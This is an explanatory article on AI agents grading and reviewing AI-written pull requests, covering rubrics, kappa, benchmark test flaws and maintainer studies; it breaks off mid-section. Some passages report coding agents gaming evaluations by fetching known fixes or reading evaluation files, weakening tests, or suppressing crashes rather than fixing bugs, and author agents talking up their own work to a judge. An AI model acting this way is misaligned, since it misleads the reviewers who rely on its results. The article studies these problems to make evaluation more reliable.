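# AI Agents Reviewing AI-Written Pull Requests: Grading Scales, Evaluator Agents and How Reliable They Are

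## What does it mean for one AI agent to review another's pull request?

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, which stores a project's source code and its history. The author submits the change, other people read it, and someone merges it into the main version or rejects it. GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, popularized this process. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace it back to the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which a moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting, using written checklists. Open-source projects later dropped the meeting and circulated changes by email. Pull requests moved the discussion to a web page next to the code.

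For most of the history of pull requests, people wrote and reviewed the changes, and software ran tests in between. AI now does both the writing and the reviewing. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task finished. It can also open pull requests. The agent that wrote a change is called its author agent. An evaluator agent assesses the change, and can open files, run code and read logs while doing so.

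### From task to merge

Suppose a web shop's order export crashes whenever an order has no delivery address. A developer describes the problem in an issue, a short description of work to do, and assigns it to an author agent. The agent makes a branch, a separate version of the code where its changes don't affect anyone else's work, then finds the export function and edits it. It may also add a test with an order that lacks an address.

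An AI reviewer has often checked a change before a pull request exists. In Copilot, GitHub's family of AI coding tools, the author agent runs Copilot's code reviewer on its own changes and revises them in response before it opens the pull request. GitHub reports that in one session the agent noticed some of its code was needlessly complicated and simplified it. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent also scans the new code for vulnerabilities and uses other tools to look for outside packages with known flaws and for passwords or keys left in the text.

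The pull request contains a description and a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Opening it usually triggers automated tests, for which a server builds the program and runs the project's test suite. Many teams want those tests to pass before a human spends time on the change, as Kamalı and colleagues note. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, automated workflows don't run on Copilot's pull requests by default until a person clicks a button to allow them, because the workflows can have access to secrets. Passing the tests shows that the tested behaviour still works. In the web shop, the author agent may have written the only test of an order without an address, in which case any misunderstanding in the fix would also be in the test.

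Next, reviewers comment on particular lines. An evaluator agent might point out that the fix handles a missing address but still crashes on an address containing only spaces. The developer can accept a suggested correction, send the comment back to the author agent with the "Fix with Copilot" button, or close it. Since August 2026, GitHub has let developers give "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason for closing a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026).

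An AI agent's review of a pull request can involve little back-and-forth. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot does not see replies to its comments. It reviews new edits only if someone asks or has changed a setting, and it may then repeat a comment that a developer has already resolved. It also reads the project's instructions for reviewers from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to try out new instructions.

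A pull request ends when somebody merges or closes it. A repository can require a number of approvals before a merge, and these must come from reviewers other than the person who asked Copilot for the change.

### Comments, grades and decisions

People use "review" for three outputs, which don't always occur together. A finding is a reviewer's report of one problem, such as a remark about blank spaces. A grade, such as "four out of five" or "ready to merge", sums up the whole change. A decision allows or blocks the merge.

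Copilot's reviewer produces all three separately. According to GitHub, it labels each comment High, Medium or Low in severity, and the label applies to that finding, not to the whole pull request. Every review now also includes an "approval assessment", which states whether Copilot considers the change ready to approve. The assessment does not count towards a repository's merge requirements, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Copilot can also give a formal approval that does count, through a separate feature that has been in public preview since September 2026 and is off by default. Administrators who switch it on can limit it to certain parts of the code, and any new edit to the pull request cancels the approval.

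Human reviewers on GitHub can choose "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes", according to its *Pull request reviews*. GitHub warns that "Request changes" is only advisory unless the repository has a rule that requires reviews, and that administrators can merge without any approval. An evaluator agent can therefore find a serious bug and grade the change as unready without affecting whether it is merged. Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and a review without comments can mean that the code is clean or that the reviewer missed a bug.

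### LLM judges and evaluator agents

A language model can grade a pull request from its prompt alone. Somebody gives it the diff, the issue and perhaps a rubric (a written list of criteria, with a description of what earns each grade), and it answers. A model that works this way is an LLM judge. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

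Here x is the item being evaluated and C is the context that comes with it. Only x, C and what the model learned in training can affect the verdict.

An evaluator agent works in a loop. It starts from a state that holds x and C, chooses an action, adds the resulting observation to the state and chooses again. It bases its verdict on the final state. An LLM judge can infer from the diff of the web shop's fix that a blank address will probably get past the new check, while an evaluator agent can create an order with a blank address, run the export and see it crash. You et al. give a code patch as one example of work whose text may lack the decisive evidence, because its effects on files and a running program appear only when it is executed.

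Their definition of an agentic judge requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and the result must affect the verdict. A fixed sequence of tests can qualify, but asking a model for the same score five times and taking the majority does not. By the same reasoning, an evaluator agent that has tools but never uses them has no advantage over an LLM judge.

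Copilot's reviewer moved towards the agentic design in March 2026. It now fetches related code, the directory structure and references as needed, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). GitHub credits the new design with an initial 8.1% increase in positive feedback. That figure measures what developers liked and doesn't show how many more bugs the reviewer found. Until August 2026, the reviewer fell back to a limited version when a repository's settings triggered an automatic review of a pull request written by Copilot's own agent.

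### Measuring a reviewer

Scoring a reviewer's findings requires a golden set, a list of known, validated problems in a set of pull requests. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real problems. Recall is the share of the known problems that the reviewer finds. Suppose the golden set lists 12 problems and the reviewer reports 10 findings, of which 6 match the list and 4 are false alarms. Precision is 6/10, or 0.60, and recall is 6/12, or 0.50.

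Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A reviewer that comments only when certain will have high precision and miss a lot, while one that flags every line will miss nothing and bury its readers. F1 combines the two into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reviewer above has an F1 of about 0.55. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 stays low when either precision or recall is low. A reviewer with perfect recall and a precision of 0.01 has an average of about 0.5 but an F1 of about 0.02. However, F1 treats missed bugs and false alarms as equally important, and few teams would. A payments team may accept many false alarms to catch one more bug, while a busy volunteer project may not.

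Grades call for a different measure, because two graders can agree by luck. If almost every pull request passes, two graders who stamp "pass" without reading will agree almost every time. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 85 of every 100 pull requests, and each passes 80 of every 100. If their grades were independent, the probability that both would pass a given pull request would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both would fail it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. This puts the graders a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is much weaker than the 85% figure suggests.

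The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens as failures become rare. If two graders each pass 95 of 100 pull requests and agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The low score is justified because the two graders never fail the same pull request.

Kappa does not measure whether the graders are correct. Two graders that run on similar models may make the same mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors), and these shared mistakes count as agreement in the kappa calculation.

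### How common the practice is

More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, about 110 million of them, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Use of AI-assisted code review grew by more than 90% over the year, according to GitHub's annual survey of activity on its site, reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

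It is harder to establish how often AI agents review agent-written pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for traces that coding agents leave, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author or a comment from an account that an AI vendor controls. They found 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review, mostly from the same product that had written the code. There were fewer than a hundred such cases in the first quarter of 2025 and roughly 80,000 in the third. Where timestamps allowed a measurement, the median wait for a first AI review ranged from half a minute for Google's Gemini Code Assist to about 18 minutes for Copilot.

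Both of their totals are lower bounds. The researchers excluded 1.7 million other candidates, nearly all because a branch name was the only sign of an agent, and their method could not detect agents that leave no trace. The 8.8% could be too high or too low, since missing authors and missing reviews push it in opposite directions, and it describes only the pull requests that the method could identify. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not observe human review, so a pull request in the 8.8% may have had several human reviewers as well, and one outside it may have had a careful human review or none.

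*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers both human and AI reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. They came from repositories starred by at least 100 users, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 59%, humans alone 10%, and both together 31%. These figures imply that AI reviewed about 35% of the whole sample and humans about 16%. The AI figure is four times what Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found, probably largely because popular projects are more likely to install review tools, so neither percentage can be taken as a rate for software in general.

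Even the human share should be discounted somewhat, because some of the comments people leave are instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check. These instructions made up 28% of human comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests in repositories that had both kinds. On the other hand, a pull request with no recorded review may still have been read, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

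These counts all come from public code, but most commercial software is private, so we have to rely on surveys for it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has an interest in customers noticing a shortage of reviewers, sponsored the survey. The 47% figure also includes organisations that do this at all, so it gives little indication of how many of their changes are reviewed this way. Meanwhile, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code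 before merging, and 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags.

Researchers with no product to sell have also found evidence of a review bottleneck. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found that developers using AI opened 23% more pull requests, while the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. They found no statistically significant increase in finished software. The longer wait is a strong reason to want agents as reviewers, whatever the quality of their reviews. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

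## How can a pull request be graded on a scale?

A team that wants to apply one standard to every pull request first has to choose what form the grade takes. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering and distinguishes pointwise evaluation, where a judge assesses one candidate on its own, from pairwise evaluation, where it compares two. A pointwise grade can be a verdict, a number or a set of smaller verdicts. This section applies the five main options to the web shop's order-export fix.

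| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | A clear answer to act on | How close the change came, and why it failed |
| Ordinal scale | 2 out of 5 | The order from worse to better | The distance between grades, which may be uneven |
| Percentage | 70% of the way to mergeable | Small differences, and progress between revisions | A fixed meaning, unless somebody defines it |
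| Checklist | 7 of 9 requirements met | Which requirements failed | Anything nobody thought to list |
| Comparison | Better than another agent's fix | Small differences between two candidates | Whether either is good enough to merge |

A percentage is ambiguous, even though it looks like the most informative of these grades. "70%" could mean that 70% of the work is finished, that a maintainer would accept the change seven times in ten, or just that the evaluator judged it fairly good. The share of work finished is hard to interpret, because the last missing line of code may be the one that prevents a crash. The chance of acceptance is easier to check, because a team can count how many changes graded around 70% its maintainers later accepted. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark of pull requests to a library of formal mathematics, has AI reviewers give each change a merge-readiness score between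 0 and 1, which is used to rank the changes. The reviewers also give a separate verdict of ready, not ready or uncertain.

Checklists suit code well because many requirements have yes-or-no answers. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a repository and write a checklist for each task. The items covered how contained the edits were, whether they met the issue's requirements, whether the author had cheated (by weakening tests, for example) and how the code would behave when run. Each item had a weight w, from 1 for "nice to have" to 3 for "must have". An LLM judge then gave each item a score s of 0 or 1 without running the code, and the total was:

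S = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Solutions that passed the benchmark's hidden tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 attempts at each of 500 tasks. For one coding model, the attempts picked by checklist score solved 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 50.2% for those picked by a judge that gave a single score between 0 and 1, and 39.6% for random picks. The checklist format may not explain the whole improvement over the single-score judge, because the agent that wrote the checklist had read the repository and the judge had not.

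A checklist can also be too strict. When a solution passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed checklist items as useful, often because the solution had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as low-value, including items that required one particular fix.

### Anchors and separate dimensions

An ordinal scale needs anchors, which are written descriptions of what earns each grade. Otherwise one evaluator's 3 may be another's 4. For the correctness of the web shop's fix, the anchors might be:

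- 5: The export works for every order the evaluator tried, including unusual addresses.
- 4: The export works for every order the shop can currently produce.
- 3: The reported crash is gone, but a plausible related order still causes one.
- 2: The reported crash still happens for some orders without an address.
- 1: The crash remains in all cases, or the change breaks other exports.

An evaluator agent can test each of these by running the export. If two evaluators disagree, they can find out who is right, which is much harder when the anchors are "good" and "excellent". *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which covered text tasks, found that more detailed instructions tended to keep scores steady when the wording of the prompt changed.

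Scope, tests, readability and security each need their own anchors. A correct fix may rewrite half the file for no reason or come without a test, and separate scores show the author agent what to improve. Separate scores are useful only if the evaluator judges each dimension separately. Human graders are prone to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, initially found signs that the effect was at least as strong in LLM judges as in trained people. A closer comparison found no clear sign that it was stronger in LLM judges than in people, so the question is still open.

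### Combining the scores

Averaging the scores for each criterion can rank a fix that still crashes above one that works. Suppose the crashing fix scores 2 for correctness and 5 each for scope, tests, readability and security. Its mean is (2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 4.4, while a working fix that scores 4 on all five has a mean of 4.0.

Giving correctness more weight doesn't help much. If it counts w times as much as each other dimension, the mean is (2w + 20) / (w + 4). Doubling the weight only lowers the grade to 4.0. Getting it below 3 takes a weight of more than 8, and the other dimensions together then make up less than a third of the grade.

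Setting a minimum score for correctness works better. The rule could be that if a change scores below 4 for correctness, its overall grade can't be higher than its correctness score. The example then gets a 2, and the mean still ranks the changes that meet the minimum. Security needs a minimum too, because tidy code doesn't make up for leaking customers' addresses. Where to set the minimums depends on the team's merge policy.

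Weighted checklists have the same weakness. If a checklist has a total weight of 40, a change that fails one must-have item with a weight of 3 scores 37/40, or about 0.93, well within the usual range for solutions that pass the tests. This matters little when choosing the best of 16 attempts, but using the score to decide merges could let a broken change through. *MathlibPR* asks reviewers to list blockers as well as rate eight dimensions, so one serious problem can stand out even if the rest is good.

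### Weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes sense for pass or fail but not for a scale where 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is. Weighted kappa counts large gaps more heavily. The most common version squares them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose a maintainer grades ten pull requests, using each grade from 1 to 5 twice. Two evaluator agents grade the same ten, also using each grade twice, and each matches the maintainer on six. Agent A is off by one grade on the other four. Agent B is off by four grades on two of them and by two grades on the other two. Chance agreement is 0.2, so ordinary kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for both agents. The average squared difference from the maintainer's grades is 0.4 for A and 4.0 for B, and chance would produce 4.0. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 4.0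 = 0.9 for A and 1 − 4.0 / 4.0 = 0 for B.

Requiring exact matches can be a harsh test for the same reason. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model grading on ordinal scales matched the reference grade exactly 44% of the time but came within one step of it 87% of the time.

A consistently harsh grader can still get a respectable weighted kappa, so it helps to compare average grades as well. If a maintainer uses grades 2 to 5 equally often and an evaluator always gives one grade less, their grades correlate perfectly and weighted kappa is about 0.71. Yet if the pass mark is 4, the evaluator fails half of the changes that the maintainer would pass. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that all its judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, and that the largest effect it measured did not show up in these figures.

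### Google's rubric study

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a shared rubric improves agreement, first among people and then between people and a model. The Google study used AI-written patches for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs.

In a study by Shi and colleagues, three of the researchers began by grading 52 patches for five bugs as valid or invalid. All the patches made the failing test pass. Each rater used a rubric they had written themselves after reading the bug report and the known correct fix. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.307. They disagreed about the bugs' root causes and about whether to accept unnecessary edits, and sometimes misunderstood the code.

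Much of the disagreement came from the rubrics. When raters graded the patches again with a colleague's rubric, their agreement with their own earlier grades was 0.35 to 0.49. Pairs of raters who used the same rubric reached 0.53 to 0.84. The three raters then settled on a template containing the root cause, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters, using rubrics written to this template, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. However, the original raters had discussed their disagreements over these same patches, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

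Writing a rubric for every bug takes time, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft them for 50 bugs, using the bug report and the correct fix. One developer edited each draft and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 rubrics. In 31 they removed unnecessary requirements, and in 10 they loosened requirements that matched the known fix so closely that other correct fixes would have failed.

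Gemini then applied the finished rubrics to 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three people graded the same patches independently. All three agreed on 81 patches and settled their differences on the rest by discussion.

| Judge compared with human consensus | All 115 patches | 81 unanimous patches |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Precision for "valid" | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Recall for "valid" | 0.93 | 0.94 |

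Precision here is the share of judge-approved patches that people also considered valid. Together, the figures imply that the judge approved 63 patches, 22 of them wrongly, and rejected 52, three of them wrongly. Its rejections were reliable but its approvals much less so, which makes it useful for filtering out bad patches before human review but risky if an approval leads straight to a merge. People had also disagreed at first about 14 of the 22 wrongly approved patches.

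The human editing made a large difference. Kappa on all 115 patches was 0.38 with Gemini's unedited drafts and 0.29 without the template. It was 0.39 when the judge had the correct fix instead of a rubric.

Gemini needed the correct fix to draft a rubric, but a new pull request doesn't come with a known correct fix. The judge also couldn't run code, and in a larger set of patches it cited compilation errors in five that had passed their tests. An evaluator agent could avoid this mistake by compiling the code. Shi and colleagues add that patches vary in how acceptable they are, so a valid-or-invalid label may exaggerate how many deserve rejection.

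### Bunched and unstable grades

A five-point scale is only useful if the evaluator uses most of it. When all five grades are equally common, each grade carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer with even odds carries one bit. *ConVAWG* (2026) used LLM judges to rate AI-written dialogues, and they gave the paper's own system a 5 in 75.1% of ratings and a 4 in another 23.2%. Grades with that distribution carry at most 0.93 bits each, less than a yes-or-no answer with even odds. The dialogues may well have been good, but such grades do little to distinguish good work from better work.

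Bunching is worse when the grades are also unstable, because two changes usually differ by at most one step, and random variation alone can produce a difference of about that size. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same responses ten times and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the most common score. Ties were also frequent, and on a scale of 1 to 5, one Llama model gave the better of two responses a higher score only about half the time.

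A team can check whether an evaluator's grades are stable by having it grade an unchanged pull request several times in fresh sessions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran a similar test on two small OpenAI models, which compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the model's majority verdict, and for 28% of the pairs more than 20% of runs did. At 20%, two runs disagree with each other about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

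The models were old, only three of the tasks involved coding, and Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality. Current evaluator agents are probably more consistent on most pull requests. But the grade matters most for changes near the pass mark, which resemble those close pairs. Consistency alone also isn't enough, since an evaluator could achieve it by giving every change a 4.

### Which format is most repeatable?

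There is little evidence that finer scales make model grades more repeatable. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored 150 text items on three scales. Agreement between people and models, measured by a coefficient with a maximum of 1, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. These differences are small, and the best scale varied between tasks. The graders could also use fractions, so the study tested the range of the scale more than the number of grades available. *PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics of 5 to 10 points with three judges and found the highest agreement at 5 points. However, it used only 30 samples, and exact matches are more likely when there are fewer grades.

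Changing a scale's range can change the grade. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Same Judgment, Different Scores*, 2026) changed only the range and kept the judge, criteria and outputs the same. After they converted all scores to a 100-point scale, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 scale. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs. On a code-generation benchmark, the share was 5.7% for a 0–100 scale but 19.4% for an unusual range of 0.3 to 0.7. Tasks that required more judgment were generally more sensitive to the range, which suggests that readability grades may depend more on the scale than correctness grades do. A team that changes its scale shouldn't compare new grades directly with old ones.

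The evidence on breaking a grade into small checks is mixed. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which graded answers to biomedical questions, replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that a single rubric came closer to expert grades than a method that split the rubric into separate criteria. The results are compatible because the first study measured agreement among models and the second measured agreement with experts. A checklist that omits something important can lead every judge to the same wrong grade. Neither study covered code review. For pull requests, yes-or-no checks seem best suited to requirements that an evaluator can test, with an anchored scale of about five points for the rest.

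Pairwise comparison can be more accurate when one candidate is better than the other. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 5,352 pairs of coding answers, one correct and one incorrect, and found that judges did better when they compared the two than when they scored each separately. Comparison works less well when the candidates are about equally good. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gave four models pairs of text responses that followed their instructions equally well. When the models scored each response separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

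Comparison also takes more judgments as the number of attempts grows. Scoring 16 attempts at a task takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Most pull requests have no alternative to compare against, so comparison is mainly useful when several agents have attempted the same issue.

### Order and length

LLM judges also respond to things unrelated to quality. The best-known examples are the order of the candidates, their length, and whether the judge's own model wrote them.

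*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested both effects on code, using the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, picked the correct program 61% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came second. Another, Qwen3-4B, had the opposite bias, picking the correct program 68% of the time when it came first and 75% when it came second, so no fixed correction would work for both models. A better safeguard is to run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

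Length can also help or hurt a response. Tripathi and colleagues took the responses their judges had rejected and made them wordier. This reversed the preference in 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases where the judge scored each response separately. Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and added a note to the prompt that described the first answer as "extended, highly detailed" and the second as concise. When the correct program came first, a GPT judge's accuracy on code generation fell from 80% to 70%, so the description seems to have counted against that program. A note calling the first program a refined revision instead raised accuracy to 89%.

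That last result is a concern for pull requests because the author agent usually writes the description and can call its own work refined or thoroughly tested. But hiding the description and comments can make grading less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw the full response, with its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code. An evaluator agent can read the description to learn what the change is supposed to do, then run the code to check the claims before grading.

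## What standard can the grades be checked against?

An evaluator agent can consistently give a pull request the same wrong grade. The only way to detect this is to compare its grades with verdicts from another source, and those verdicts contain errors too. For most changes, the source can be automated tests or the project's maintainers, who decide what to merge. Tests are quick, inexpensive to run and usually repeatable. Maintainers can judge things that no test covers, but their time is expensive and they often disagree.

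### What tests miss

Most research on coding agents relies on tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with the pull request that originally fixed it. The agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a change must pass two kinds of test. The first kind fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second kind, regression tests, passes before and after the fix and shows whether a change has broken something else.

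Tests cover only some of what a program does. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a change "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and correct only if it behaves as intended. The difference can be large. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing wrong fixes that looked right and adding tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the changes that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

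Some of those rejections may be mistaken, because a new test can require something that the issue never asked for. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study, PatchDiff, which compared 877 test-passing changes with the original fixes and found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260 of them. The PatchDiff researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The web shop's export could raise the same problem if one fix leaves the address column blank, another writes "none", and the issue doesn't specify which is right.

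### The Northwestern study of security patches

Benchmarks for security fixes often use an even narrower test, checking only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) compares this test with a stricter standard, using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. After an agent patched a bug, the researchers checked that the program built, ran the crashing input ten times and ran the project's existing regression tests. They then ran the tests that the project's developers had added with their own fix.

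A bug in PHP's `range()` function shows why the developers' tests matter. The function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed when given a number and an empty array. The developers corrected the condition that decides whether to treat the inputs as text. A more defensive patch could raise an error when either input isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and "0", which PHP is meant to accept. Only the developers' new test catches this mistake.

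| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing regression tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones, since each model's patches passed them on about 95% to 97% of the bugs. Suppose an evaluator agent approved exactly those Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash. It would agree perfectly with the crash test, but 33 of the 101 patches it approved would fail the developers' stricter tests, so its precision against those tests would be 67%.

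Newer models score close to the maximum on the crash test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 C/C++ vulnerabilities. The researchers warn that the agent may have memorised the developers' fixes, or suppressed the crashes without fixing the vulnerabilities.

Some agents in the Northwestern study found the answers in the test setup. One had web access and fetched the original fix with its fourth tool call. Another searched the project's history for an earlier related bug and copied that fix almost line for line, which a human developer might well have done too. A third could read the evaluation's files, which led it to the correct patch, and it made identical edits. Test results can't distinguish these patches from ones an agent worked out for itself. The researchers found the copying by reading the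 trajectories.

The setup could also record correct work as a failure. One agent fixed a bug correctly and updated the project's test file to match. The developers' tests changed the same file, so the evaluation software couldn't add them and recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the affected test files before adding the developers' tests.

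The instructions also affected the score. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the programs, it stopped the crash for 92% of the 25 C/C++ bugs, up from 72%. The share of bugs for which its patch passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or by two bugs. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change could easily be chance. The sample also probably favours well-maintained projects, because the researchers left out bugs whose fixes came without useful tests.

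### When tests reject good changes

The developers' tests are stricter than a crash test, but they can reject other fixes that work, because developers usually write tests to check their own fix. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

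In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task asked for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the issue. A working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

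OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Engineers and AI agents both examined the suspect tasks, and the engineers were more likely to call them broken. They differed most over tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review that relied on agents.

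An evaluator agent can write its own tests, but those need checking too. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks to measure whether AI-written tests can distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the known fix in 59.29% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.21% of tasks. This criterion is demanding because one mistake fails the whole task. The labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, which are themselves flawed.

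Tests also become a less reliable standard once the author agent has used them to revise its code. In another study described by Wu and colleagues, 21.8% of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed a set of AI-written tests failed the hidden tests. After the model revised its work using feedback from the AI-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5%. An evaluator agent that reruns the author agent's tests is therefore repeating a check that the author agent has already used to revise the code.

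### METR's maintainer studies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review in August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

Four of those 15 had passed the tests. One still had a fault in its core functionality, all four needed better tests, and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with the 1.3 hours people had averaged on the original tasks, so the agent had done useful work but hadn't finished it. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

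In METR's larger study of March 2026, four maintainers of established Python projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 SWE-bench Verified issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code can have recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a merged change.

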